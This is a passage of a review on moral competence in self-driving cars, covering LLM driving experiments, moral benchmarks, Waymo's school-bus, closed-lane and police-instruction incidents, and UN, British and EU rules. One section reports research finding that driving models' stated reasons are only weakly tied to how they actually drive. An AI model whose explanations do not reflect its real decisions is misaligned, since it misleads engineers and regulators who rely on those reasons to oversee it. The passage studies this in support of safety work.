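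The model's overtaking decisions varied sensibly with the safety margin but less consistently with the presence of a car waiting behind. A waiting car raised the chance of overtaking here, but on the otherwise empty road, overtaking was less common when a car was waiting. The time spent following the cyclist had no detectable effect (p = 0.70), even though delay and the cyclist's discomfort were among the experts' main reasons for overtaking. The test may have missed a response to discomfort because the researchers assume that cyclists become uncomfortable after 10 seconds, and the shortest time they tried was 12 seconds.

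The researchers did not expect a passenger's hurry to make the model less likely to overtake. The experts held that breaking a traffic rule must serve the public and not just the people in the car, so by their principle the model was right not to overtake more often when a passenger was in a hurry. That principle does not clearly explain why the hurry should count against overtaking.

Limiting the length of the explanation had the largest effect, although that length has nothing to do with whether the cyclist is safe. The limit made overtaking more common on the empty road but stopped it entirely when a car was 8.5 seconds away.

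### Written tests of moral competence

The researchers at Delft gave the model a list of relevant facts, but a car on a real street would have to pick out those facts itself. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested this ability separately in *Discerning What Matters*. They asked six language models to identify the morally relevant features of a story, weigh them, explain why they matter, reach a judgement, and say what else they would need to know. Members of the public then compared pairs of answers, some from models and some from people, and chose the better one on each of the five abilities.

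In the first experiment, with 12 published stories and 590 assessors, no model did significantly worse than the human respondents on any of the five abilities. However, the first ability is easy to show with published stories, because they already leave out irrelevant details and use words like "steal" that signal what is at stake.

For the second experiment, the researchers prepared 12 new stories that left out the loaded words and hid the relevant features among irrelevant details. Three of the six models were now significantly worse than people at finding those features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest score, −0.35 on a Bradley-Terry scale, meaning assessors would prefer the human answer about 59% of the time. Two models were also worse at weighing the features. None of the six differed significantly from people in giving reasons or reaching conclusions. Professional philosophers did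 no better than anyone else.

The comparison is demanding because the researchers chose the best of several human answers to each story. It may also favour GPT-4o, which helped to rewrite the new stories and was one of the three models that performed as well as people at finding the features. All six models are now old, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones. The experiment is more useful as a warning about test design, because a driving model that reads "a child is about to run into the road" has an easier task than one that must notice a pair of shoes under a parked van.

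### Tests of what a system does

A system that writes well about a dilemma can still act badly in it, so some tests measure only actions. For *MoralityGym* (2026), Rosen, Singh and colleagues built 98 small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. A simulated robot has to reach a goal while trolleys head towards people, animals or other robots, and it can pull levers or push bystanders.

A *morality chain* ranks the norms that apply. One chain, for instance, puts not harming anyone by direct force above minimising deaths. This resembles a rulebook, but it produces a single score by giving higher norms much larger weights. The lowest norm has a weight of 1, and each norm above it has the weight

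w = (sum of all lower weights + 1) / β,

where β is the smallest difference in compliance that should count. If β is 0.01, the second norm has a weight of 200 and the third 20,200. An improvement of one percentage point on a higher norm then outweighs perfect compliance with everything below it.

On the basic lever problem, a robot trained only to reach its goal scored 0.04 out of 1, compared with 0.30 for one that acted at random. A robot that also lost reward for breaking norms scored 0.94. Another, trained with a standard safety-research method that sets a limit on moral violations, scored 0.02. A system given moral information may therefore not learn to use it.

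The scores also need careful interpretation. In one self-sacrifice scenario, a robot acting at random scored 0.96, while a robot trained under a different kind of moral constraint scored 0.85. The grid worlds track which norms the robot breaks, so the robot never has to work out what is morally relevant, which was the hard part for Kilov's language models.

#### Moral tests for a whole driving system

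Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, come closer to real driving. They use metamorphic testing, which helps when engineers don't know the right output for any single case but do know how the outputs for different cases should relate. *MarMot* (2023) gives the example of slightly brightening a photograph, which should leave an image classifier's answer almost unchanged. Tang and colleagues propose four such relations for unavoidable crashes:

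- Changing only a person's age, sex or skin tone must not change how the car drives.
- The car must be less likely to hit a person than an animal.
- If it has to hit one of two groups, it must hit the smaller one.
- It must be more likely to hit pedestrians who are breaking traffic rules than pedestrians who are obeying them.

Researchers tried the method on the built-in driver of a commercial simulator, starting the car at speeds such as 100 km/h so that it could not stop before a crossing. With a woman straight ahead and a girl in the lane to the left, the driver tended to hit the girl. With a pedestrian and a boar on the crossing, it hit the pedestrian.

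It is unclear what caused either result. Swapping the woman and the girl would show whether age or position affected the outcome, but the paper describes no such run. A driving system can also fail this kind of test because of its sensors rather than its priorities. Tang and colleagues cite research in which detection software missed children at a rate 20.14% higher than it missed adults.

The relations are open to question. The first, which ignores age, may be right when a crash is certain, but in everyday driving it would forbid a car from giving a child more room than an adult. The last two draw on surveys that made people choose a side. Relations for everyday driving, such as one that forbids a car from letting its gap to a cyclist shrink when the cyclist starts to wobble, would be more useful and easier to agree on.

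### Whether the stated reason steers the car

Vision-language-action models produce both a reason and a path, so researchers can test how the two are connected. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including Alpamayo-R1 and its successor, in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They kept the camera images the same, rewrote the reason the model had given and let the model calculate a new path. In one example, they replaced a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian with a statement that the way ahead was clear.

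Any change of wording might disturb the path a little, so they also paraphrased each reason without altering its meaning, and subtracted the effect:

effect of meaning = change in path after the altered reason − change in path after the paraphrase.

Altering the meaning changed the path much less than blanking out the cameras did. In a second test, the researchers edited the images to remove the object the model had named as its reason, then checked whether the reason and the path both changed. They conclude that the reasons these models give are only weakly connected to how the models drive.

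This is compatible with the 37% improvement in consistency that NVIDIA reports. A sentence and a path can agree because both depend on the same images, even if neither influences the other. Suryana and colleagues add that labels written after watching a video describe what someone did, but not necessarily why. A model trained on such labels may learn to produce plausible explanations separately from its decisions.

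Defenders of these models have two replies. First, blanking out the cameras is so drastic that almost any other change will look small by comparison. Second, if the cameras show a pedestrian, the car should ignore a sentence claiming that the road is clear, so a weak connection may make the car safer.

The second reply is good, but it gives up the idea that the sentence explains the car's driving. Engineers still have to change the scene and measure the path to find out what does. The Delft study changed the facts, but its main results are the model's written choices. The researchers also connected the model to a car in the CARLA simulator, where it overtook the cyclist on an otherwise empty road and stayed behind when another car was coming. That is encouraging, but it covers only two situations.

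### Whether language models are fast enough

In the Delft study, the model took 17 to 20 seconds to answer when it compared both options at length. An oncoming car 8.5 seconds away would have passed before the answer arrived. Answers with short explanations took 4 to 6 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h covers at least 55 metres. The simulated car dealt with the delay by following the cyclist until the model answered, which would not work if a child ran into the road.

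Models designed for cars are much faster. NVIDIA reports a delay of 99 milliseconds in road tests, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 metres. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) still identifies writing out the reasoning as the main bottleneck in a model of the same family.

A car also doesn't need to reason in words about everything. It can spend several seconds deciding whether to keep waiting behind a parked van while a faster component handles emergencies. Some developers use language models only during training, to supervise a smaller planner or transfer knowledge to it. The car then doesn't have to run a slow model, but it also produces no reasons for anyone to check.

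Shortening a model's reasoning can change its decisions. In the Delft study, limiting the reasoning to a few sentences reduced overtaking from 93% to zero in one scene and increased it in another. Engineers who shorten the reasoning to save time should test the model's decisions again, even if the shorter explanations still read well.

### Whether a good score is only imitation

In *Position*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between predicting the moral judgements that a group of people would make and reaching a judgement by applying a principle to the relevant features of a case. A model can predict judgements without applying a principle, and Kierans and colleagues find that most existing tests measure prediction. A driving model could similarly pass a moral test because the test scenes resemble its training data.

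The best reply is to use scenes that are unlikely to be in the model's training data, as Kilov and colleagues did with their new stories. A tester could have someone push a broken scooter along a cycle lane at dusk, then vary how steadily they walk and the colour of their coat. The test needs both kinds of variation because a car that brakes hard for everybody would pass any test of fairness by treating all pedestrians equally. This illustrates the warning in *MarMot* that satisfying one relation doesn't guarantee correct behaviour.

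If a car passes many such tests, it matters much less whether it does so by imitation, since the functional claim requires only behaviour that follows the relevant reasons. The doubt remains for scenes unlike those tested. It also arises again with each new version of the software, because retraining a network to fix one behaviour can unintentionally change another.

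## How robotaxis handle norms on public roads

Robotaxis on public roads meet situations that no tester would think to write, and they now do so on a scale that no laboratory could match. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that a November 2026 recall covered 4,488 cars, apparently Waymo's entire driverless fleet. By the end of June, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The total would have passed 350 million by December at the pace Waymo reported earlier in the year, which was over 4 million miles a week.

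### The crash record

The best current comparison with human drivers comes from Waymo itself. The company compares the crashes it must report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, with an estimate of the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The estimate uses police records from the same areas, adjusted to match the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most. The comparison includes crashes regardless of who caused them and leaves out freeways.

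| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | −82% |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury, involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

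These differences are too large to explain away easily. The any-injury benchmark corrects for the roughly 32% of human drivers' injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without the correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The figures also partly address Hölzer's worry about danger shifting to pedestrians and cyclists. Injury crashes involving either group fell by more than injury crashes overall, although the comparison does not separate children from adults.

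Waymo chose the method and has an interest in the result. But the crash reports are public, so other researchers can check the count. The journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* also accepted an earlier study by Waymo that covered 56.7 million miles. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts consider the data limited because the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. The average human driver is also a fairly low standard, since the police records include people who were drunk or looking at their phones. Three serious crashes are too few to reveal much about rare disasters.

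The comparison has two other gaps that concern norms. First, it includes only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car, because police records count vehicles in the same way. If a robotaxi brakes for no good reason and the two cars behind it collide only with each other, the comparison leaves the crash out. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas made the same criticism of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Second, nearly half of the injury crashes in the comparison are rear-end collisions, but the table does not show how many followed braking that a human driver would not have expected.

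Crash records also leave out violations that hurt nobody. If a car drives past a school bus while a child is crossing and nobody is hurt, the mile is still counted as safe. The crash record therefore shows that a car can be much safer than human drivers, but not that it is morally competent. Evidence about how cars handle norms has to come from individual incidents, and the same incident can have several explanations. The car may have failed to perceive something, or its software may have lacked a rule or ranked two rules in the wrong order. It may also have applied a rule where the reason for the rule was absent.

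### Stopped school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and stay stopped, because children may be about to cross. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them. One drove past while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

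In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained why some of its cars had moved off while waiting for school buses. Its software already had features to keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. These features had caused no such trouble until a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved off to clear the way. Waymo linked 12 citations from police and school districts to this behaviour.

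Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated every affected car so that staying stopped for a school bus with flashing lights took priority over getting out of another vehicle's way. The company treated the problem as a ranking error, and a rulebook that ranked those two rules correctly would have prevented it.

However, the two norms did not conflict. A bus with its stop arm out is not trying to leave, so nobody can be delaying it. A driver who knows why people make way for buses would see at once that the reason does not apply. The software found a conflict only because its prediction was wrong. The new ranking is a sensible repair because it protects children from a whole class of prediction errors, but it does not improve the software's predictions of when a bus is about to leave.

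Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses illegally. By January 2026, Austin's school district had counted 24 violations in total, including some after Waymo had tested its software on the district's buses (Ekbatani, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, 2026). Waymo had refused a request from the Texas authorities to suspend its service in school districts, saying its fixes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

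In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing it. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and violations lead to citations only if somebody records them. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents.

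### The car that stopped first

In one of those later incidents, on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a wide street in Austin to pick up students. According to a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop (*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026). Three human drivers then passed the bus on its own side of the road, and a fourth passed it on the Waymo's side.

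Up to this point, the robotaxi had done better than four people. But its software could not identify with certainty what it had detected, so it sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the driver behind it did the same, but nobody was hurt.

The November update could not have prevented this violation. There is no sign that the car tried to get out of the bus's way. It waited, as it should have, until a person gave it false information. Two violations that look identical to a bus driver can therefore have different causes, and a company that fixes one cause may sincerely believe it has solved the problem.

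The incident also shows that remote staff in this arrangement work as extra sensors, not as sources of moral judgement. The agent had only to supply a fact, and the software already contained the rule for acting on it. Nobody asked the agent whether it was right to go or whether children were nearby. An agent who had been asked "is it safe and proper to pass?" might have looked at the pavement and noticed the students.

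Even a reliable answer may not be enough when so much depends on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software puts the chance of active signals at 80%, and that agents get such questions wrong 2% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is still

(0.8 × 0.02) / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.98) ≈ 7.5%.

A careful driver would not pass a bus to save half a minute if there were a 7.5% chance that children were boarding it. If a second agent independently answered "No", that chance would fall to about 0.2%. The software therefore needs to weigh an agent's answer against its own evidence and the harm a mistake could cause. If it treats the agent's answer as final, calling a person can make the car behave worse than it would have alone.

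Requests for help can also outnumber the staff who answer them, as they did at dark traffic lights during San Francisco's power cut. One car waiting at a junction for advice is a minor nuisance, but dozens waiting at once obstruct the streets while the city's fire engines are busy. In San Francisco, each car decided to stop without accounting for how many others were doing the same.

The design-only claim therefore depends on a fallback that works only if the person has enough time and a good view, and is asked the right question.

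### Closed freeway lanes

In 2026, Waymo had more trouble with construction-zone closures than with any other road norm. On 19 April, five of its cars drove past signs closing a freeway ramp in Phoenix and entered a planned construction zone, eight days after another car made a similar mistake. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says its software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

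Both explanations are plausible, and they call for different repairs. The car's perception needs repair if it does not recognise cones as a closure, while its ranking of priorities needs repair if it recognises the closure but enters anyway to avoid slow traffic. The ranking problem arises because the car does not represent why the lane is closed. A planner that mainly avoids collisions can rate an empty lane behind a row of cones as the safest place on the road, whereas a human driver knows that the lane is empty because people on foot may be working there.

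The clusters also show that when a fleet repeats a mistake, the workers in the closed lane have to face it each time. Five or seven human drivers would rarely make the same odd error on the same day.

Waymo restricted freeway driving and resumed it on 25 June after making several changes. The new software recognised construction zones better, ranked them above other freeway hazards, and slowed the car whenever it detected that the car might be in one. The company also arranged better warning of planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help. Slowing down is the most general of these changes, because it makes the car more cautious when the software cannot determine whether a norm applies.

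This did not stop the incidents. Rivers reports that Waymo recorded eight more in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Then a Waymo met a rolling roadblock, in which police cars weave slowly across all the lanes of a freeway to hold traffic back. The robotaxi tried to overtake them and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. Woodard (2026), in *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By*, places the incident in San Francisco.

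California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, saying that their repeatedly entering construction zones was an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway driving throughout the United States. It filed a second recall in November and is still working on a permanent remedy.

The roadblock is the most revealing of these incidents because the journalist who discussed it had once faced the same situation. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes meeting a rolling roadblock for the first time after moving to California and not knowing what it was. Hogan slowed down and stayed behind the police, reasoning that an officer who swerves across the road with lights flashing does not want anyone to pass. Hogan had no rule for rolling roadblocks but could infer the police's aim from their behaviour. Scheutz wanted robots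 to have this ability for unforeseen situations.

### Instructions from the police

Waymo's other November recall concerned how its cars respond to police officers directing traffic. A Waymo obeyed an officer's directions at a junction, something temporarily blocked the officer from view, and a collision followed, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Ranking an officer's instructions above lights and signs does not solve this problem. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals.

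If that is what happened, the car detected the officer and gave the right priority to its rule about obeying officers, but it had no rule that an order still applies when the person who gave it is hidden behind a lorry. People find this too obvious to mention. The order was meant to keep the car out of the way of other traffic, and that traffic is still there.

Waymo completed an update on 6 November. An engineer could fix this fault by having the software remember the last instruction for a set number of seconds. A more general fix would also have to recognise when an instruction no longer applies, such as when the officer has walked back to the patrol car or the traffic lights are working again. Hogan raises further questions that a timer would not answer, such as what a car should do when someone other than a police officer waves it through a red light.

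Later that month, a Waymo drove through police tape at a crash scene in Phoenix, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Waymo Robotaxi Crosses Police Tape at Phoenix Crash Scene, Prompting Safety Concerns* (2026). The sensors may have missed the tape, which is thin and moves in the wind. The software could equally have detected it but classified it as harmless, like a plastic bag, because driving through either does no damage. Determining which happened would require the car's own records, because a video cannot show this.

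### Robotaxis that meet each other

Traffic rules do not cover every situation. In October 2026, pedestrians filmed a Zoox, a Waymo and a Tesla Cybercab facing one another, none able to get past. Herger (2026) suggests in *First Robotaxi Triell* that companies trained their cars to cope with erratic human drivers, but that robotaxis behave erratically in a different way.

The cause of this standoff is unknown, but one could arise if each car's planner waits until the others have clearly committed themselves, in which case all of them can stay there indefinitely. People usually resolve such a deadlock when somebody loses patience or waves. Adding a random delay before each car tries to move would often break the tie. Companies could also agree on a convention or let their cars communicate by radio. These solutions require a shared norm but not moral judgement, and the companies have to create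 that norm together because none of them can set it for the others.

### A child in Santa Monica

In the incident that is hardest to classify, the robotaxi may have done better than a person would have. In January 2026, a child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and a Waymo hit her. Education Week (2026) reports that other children and a crossing guard were nearby. Waymo says its technology detected the child as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV.

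The computer never looks away from the road, and a distracted driver could easily have hit her much harder. The reduction in pedestrian injuries suggests that this constant attention also prevents many crashes. In the last second before a collision, fast detection and hard braking matter more than moral ability.

Whether the car behaved considerately depends on what it did in the seconds before the child appeared. A school, a crossing guard, a group of children and an SUV that hid part of the road were all reasons to slow down. The car should therefore be compared with a careful parent who knows the street at drop-off time, as well as with an alert driver travelling at the same speed. NHTSA and the NTSB have opened investigations. If they find that the car had already slowed in response to those signs, the incident will be evidence of reason-responsiveness as well as quick reflexes.

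### Two ways to read the repairs

Hogan expects engineers to fix such problems one at a time: "Recall by recall, we'll turn these Waymos into upstanding citizens." On one reading of the record, this approach is the problem, because Waymo has needed separate repairs for school buses, cones and officers who step out of view, although a competent driver handles all of them with the same few abilities. Such a driver recognises that someone with authority has changed the usual rules, works out whom the change protects, and follows it until it clearly ends.

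The timing supports this reading. After the June update, the cars failed again with closed lanes and then with a roadblock made of moving police cars, which they should have handled better if the update had given them a general grasp of closed roads. The school bus problem began when a change to prediction made the cars break a norm that they had apparently been following. Even after engineers patch a fault, the next release can introduce a similar one.

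According to the other reading, the repairs show that the car doesn't need moral competence. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents of October and November, and none from the school bus fault behind the 2025 recall. People break these norms too. On the morning the Waymo passed a school bus in Austin, five human drivers passed the same bus. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass buses improperly when it decided on the school bus recall. An update also reaches thousands of cars at once. If the cars are already involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would be, engineers can keep patching the cars while they continue to prevent injuries.

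This reading is strongest for norms that are common and clearly defined. School buses in a district have similar lights and stop arms, so engineers can collect examples, test a fix and measure whether it worked. A car that reliably stops for school buses protects children just as well as a driver who thinks about why the law exists.

The evidence of safety is weaker for closed lanes. Even if each entry carried a 24% risk of a collision, eleven entries in a row without one would happen about one time in twenty. Road workers turn their backs on a closed lane because they trust drivers to stay out of it, so, like cross traffic at a green light, they may be unable to protect themselves when a car breaks the norm. Waymo's injury comparison leaves out freeways, so it cannot settle how dangerous these entries are.

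Waymo also responds to some problems by not driving where they occur. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company reported that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. NHTSA records that while Waymo worked on a remedy, it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps. It took the same approach when it withdrew from freeways. These decisions illustrate the design-only claim, since people at the company recognised that the cars could not handle a situation and kept them out of it. But they recognised this only after a series of incidents, and they cannot draw a service area in a city that excludes school buses, police officers and roadworks.

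Waymo's excellent safety record depends on people as well as on the cars. Its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver, but remote staff supported them, engineers restricted the service when something went wrong, and a safety board decided on recalls. These people supply much of the judgement that the software lacks. They are least effective when a car first meets a moving roadblock, because they have little time to think.

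How the cars handle unfamiliar situations would be a better test than the number of recalls. Waymo could publish the share of new kinds of closures and police instructions that its cars handled acceptably before anyone wrote a patch for them. The repairs would be adding up to a general ability if that share rose from year to year. If it stayed flat while the list of patches grew, Waymo would still be relying on people on the road to encounter each kind of failure before it was fixed.

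## What the law requires of the driving system

Regulators have to decide whether a car may drive itself before it has a driving record, so they need a standard they can apply in advance. The rules that set this standard seldom mention morality, but they require a driving system to be careful, take account of other people and not disrupt traffic unreasonably. A car cannot do all that just by avoiding collisions, so the law may already require some moral competence.

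### The competent and careful driver

In June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules approved two closely matched texts on automated driving. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains which countries each text is for. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places where an authority must approve a vehicle before anyone can sell it, such as the EU, Japan and South Korea. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries such as the United States, Canada and China, which each decide how much of it to put into their own law.

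Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. The law firm Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the global text into its own regulations (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026), so Waymo's cars may never have to meet it there. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules.

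Under both texts, a driving system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Regulation 185 states this only as a general concept. The proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have each manufacturer explain how it interprets and applies the concept. The manufacturer could compare the car with a reference driver, a model of how a good driver performs, or check that the car behaves as good drivers do. The guidance does not favor either method.

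Whether a car passes can depend on the details of the comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car is driving past a school at 50 km/h when a child steps out 15 metres ahead, and that the car and any human driver would brake at 7 m/s². A reference driver at the same speed takes one second to react and hits the child at about 48 km/h. The car reacts in 0.3 seconds and hits the child at about 23 km/h. But a driver who had noticed the school and slowed to 30 km/h would have stopped in time, even with a one-second reaction. If the comparison starts everyone at the same speed, the car gets credit for reacting quickly and no penalty for failing to slow down near the school.

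### Arguing that a car is safe

The UN texts contain few pass-or-fail tests and instead require the manufacturer to submit a *safety case*, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence meant to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. One claim might be that the car stays stopped while a school bus's lights are flashing. The argument would explain how the software recognises the bus and what priority it gives the duty to wait, and the evidence would come from simulations, test tracks and public roads. Auditors also examine how the company manages safety.

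*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) separates requirements that engineers can test directly from "soft" requirements, for which the rules provide no strict metric. For a soft requirement, the manufacturer shows how the car responds in relevant scenarios and argues that the response is good enough. The manufacturer would have to use this method to show that the car is considerate toward a nervous cyclist.

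A safety case requires designers to write down their judgements, so an official can question them. However, it can cover only the hazards that somebody thought of, and it can go out of date quickly. A case written in July 2025 could have shown that Waymo's cars waited properly for school buses, but the August software release would have made it wrong. The UN texts therefore also require companies to monitor their cars in service and report what goes wrong.

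### Conduct towards other people

Under the main crash provisions of the draft global text, which Sidley quotes, the car's driving must not cause a collision, and when the car can't avoid one, it must aim to reduce the severity. The second duty covers a case that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety leaves out, since as written it doesn't require a car with priority to brake if braking can't prevent the crash.

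"Cause" could mean several things. A proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) would require a manufacturer to find the root cause of any collision during testing and address every factor in which the driving system played a role. This is broader than legal fault. A car that brakes for no reason and is hit from behind has played a role in the collision, even if the other driver was following too closely.

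The car must also obey the traffic laws of wherever it is driving. GlobalAutoRegs describes 398 criteria, covering 12 core driving tasks, that researchers in China developed to test this. A checklist that long can cover many written rules, but it would include a case such as an officer hidden behind a lorry only if somebody had thought to add it.

Another provision forbids unreasonable disruption of traffic. Britain proposed guidance clarifying that this doesn't include normal driving, such as joining from a slip road or waiting to turn, even though other people have to adjust their speed. Whether a car waiting behind a broken-down van causes unreasonable delay depends on how long it has waited, how many people are stuck and whether the other lane is clear. The Delft experts gave much the same reasons for overtaking a cyclist. Like the Dutch ban on impeding traffic, the provision can conflict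 with strict obedience to traffic rules.

The proposed guidance on police and other officials requires less of the car. The driving system must have ways to detect and respond to instructions, such as to pull over or avoid a road. But the car itself need not understand the officer, because the manufacturer may rely on remote staff to do so or let the officer drive the car.

The rules are less developed for what happens after a car stops. *Automated vehicles*, a 2026 paper on how cars start moving again after a stop, notes that the two main safety standards cover driving only until the car stops. Cruise's car had already stopped when it began to pull over with a woman underneath it.

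Even defining a road user raises the moral question of whether to include animals. GlobalAutoRegs records that Sentient Futures, an organisation taking part in the UN discussions, proposed including them. Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The experts agreed to discuss the matter further, and noted that the draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists.

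#### Records and learning

The car must carry a recorder for safety-relevant data, protected against tampering and readable in a standard format. Manufacturers must promptly report critical events, including collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the operating domain. These recordings and reports provide some of the evidence needed after a crash. A company could still describe the evidence selectively, as Cruise did, but an investigator would notice more easily.

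A recorder's data may still not show why a car made a manoeuvre, especially if one large network controls the car. Japan asked governments and companies about such systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the respondents generally thought that Regulation 185 could apply to these systems without special treatment, but agreed that explainability matters for finding the cause of a failure. Japan wants to explore explainability further.

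Sandhu and colleagues point out that the UN framework assumes a car will not learn while it drives in ways that change its behaviour. In Malle and Scheutz's account, people continually update their norms by watching one another. Under the UN rules, the company has to update the car's norms and release the changes as new software. A car may still detect and respond to unusual driving on a particular street, but it may not change its own priorities there.

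### Britain's ten principles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving vehicle to travel "safely and legally", and requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles for judging the first of these. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) contains a draft, which was open for comment until 9 September. It proposes ten principles, and at least six of them call for norm sensitivity:

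| Principle | What the car has to detect |
|---|---|
| 1. Follow traffic law and the Highway Code | Which rules apply, including temporary ones |
| 3. Respond to hazards early | Which response suits the context |
| 5. Be predictable | What other people expect |
| 7. Interact safely with all road users | Who is most at risk and needs consideration |
| 8. Interact safely with emergency services | Who has authority and what they want |
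| 10. Suit the territory | How local rules and driving differ |

Under Principle 6, a car should avoid disproportionately raising the risk to any group of road users. Hölzer warned that total crash figures could conceal such a shift in risk. The remaining principles cover vehicle control, road and weather conditions, and staying within the system's limits.

Under Principle 10, the human driving data used as a benchmark for the car should represent drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. This excludes drunk drivers, but it could also exclude sensible drivers who cross a solid line to pass a broken-down van.

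#### When the principles conflict

The draft doesn't rank the principles or explain what a car should do when they conflict. Suppose an ambulance comes up behind a self-driving car at a red light, and the car could make way by edging over the stop line. Principle 1 counts against moving, while principle 8 might favour it. The principles alone don't settle what the car should do, but it should probably stay where it is, because British law gives ordinary drivers no general permission to pass a red light for an ambulance.

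One reason for the omission is that the principles guide the Secretary of State rather than the car. The minister must have "particular regard" to them when deciding whether to authorise a vehicle, and can weigh a weakness under one against strengths under the others. The Act also treats a vehicle as travelling "legally" if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low, rather than requiring it never to commit one. This gives the minister some discretion, but the manufacturer still has to choose a ranking for the planner.

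#### Why explainability is missing

The Department for Transport considered a separate principle on explainability but decided that explainability, like resistance to cyberattacks, was "best dealt with elsewhere". It wants the statement to focus on whether a vehicle can drive safely and legally. It also left cooperation with investigations and learning from incidents to other parts of the regulatory system, which include powers to demand data and an independent investigator.

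That division is reasonable for explaining a crash, since the company has to do most of the explaining. It works less well for deciding whether to authorise a car. If a car slows down outside every school in a test, the examiner needs to know whether it is responding to the children or to the speed limit. The examiner could find out by varying the scene, without a written explanation from the car, but the draft does not require such tests.

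### Harm that nobody can avoid

The best-known legal limits on crash decisions began with twenty rules published in 2017 by an ethics commission that Germany's transport ministry had appointed. The commission put human life ahead of animals and property. It prohibited distinguishing between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition when a crash is unavoidable. It also rejected offsetting one victim against another, but thought programming a car to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable.

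The commission doubted that anyone could program a real choice between lives in a way that was beyond ethical question. A court can excuse a driver after considering all the circumstances of the emergency, but designers have to write a general rule beforehand. Lin points out that programmers have time to get it right, but they still have to do so without knowing the details of the case.

Germany put part of the code into its Road Traffic Act in 2021. A driving system must be designed to avoid and reduce harm, and must give human life the highest priority when some harm is unavoidable. If it cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics.

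The EU adopted a similar ban in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which sets approval rules for fully automated vehicles. It adds that the car may not put the lives of people inside it above the lives of people outside. Designers should also take road users' vulnerability into account.

Under these rules, a planner could not use a valence for age or sex to choose between two lives, so most of the Moral Machine's preferences could not be used. An owner also could not reduce the weight given to people outside the car to protect the passenger. The Munich planner's exclusion of age fits the rules well, and counting everyone's risk equally is easier to defend than Evans and colleagues' suggestion that a passenger might deserve some extra protection.

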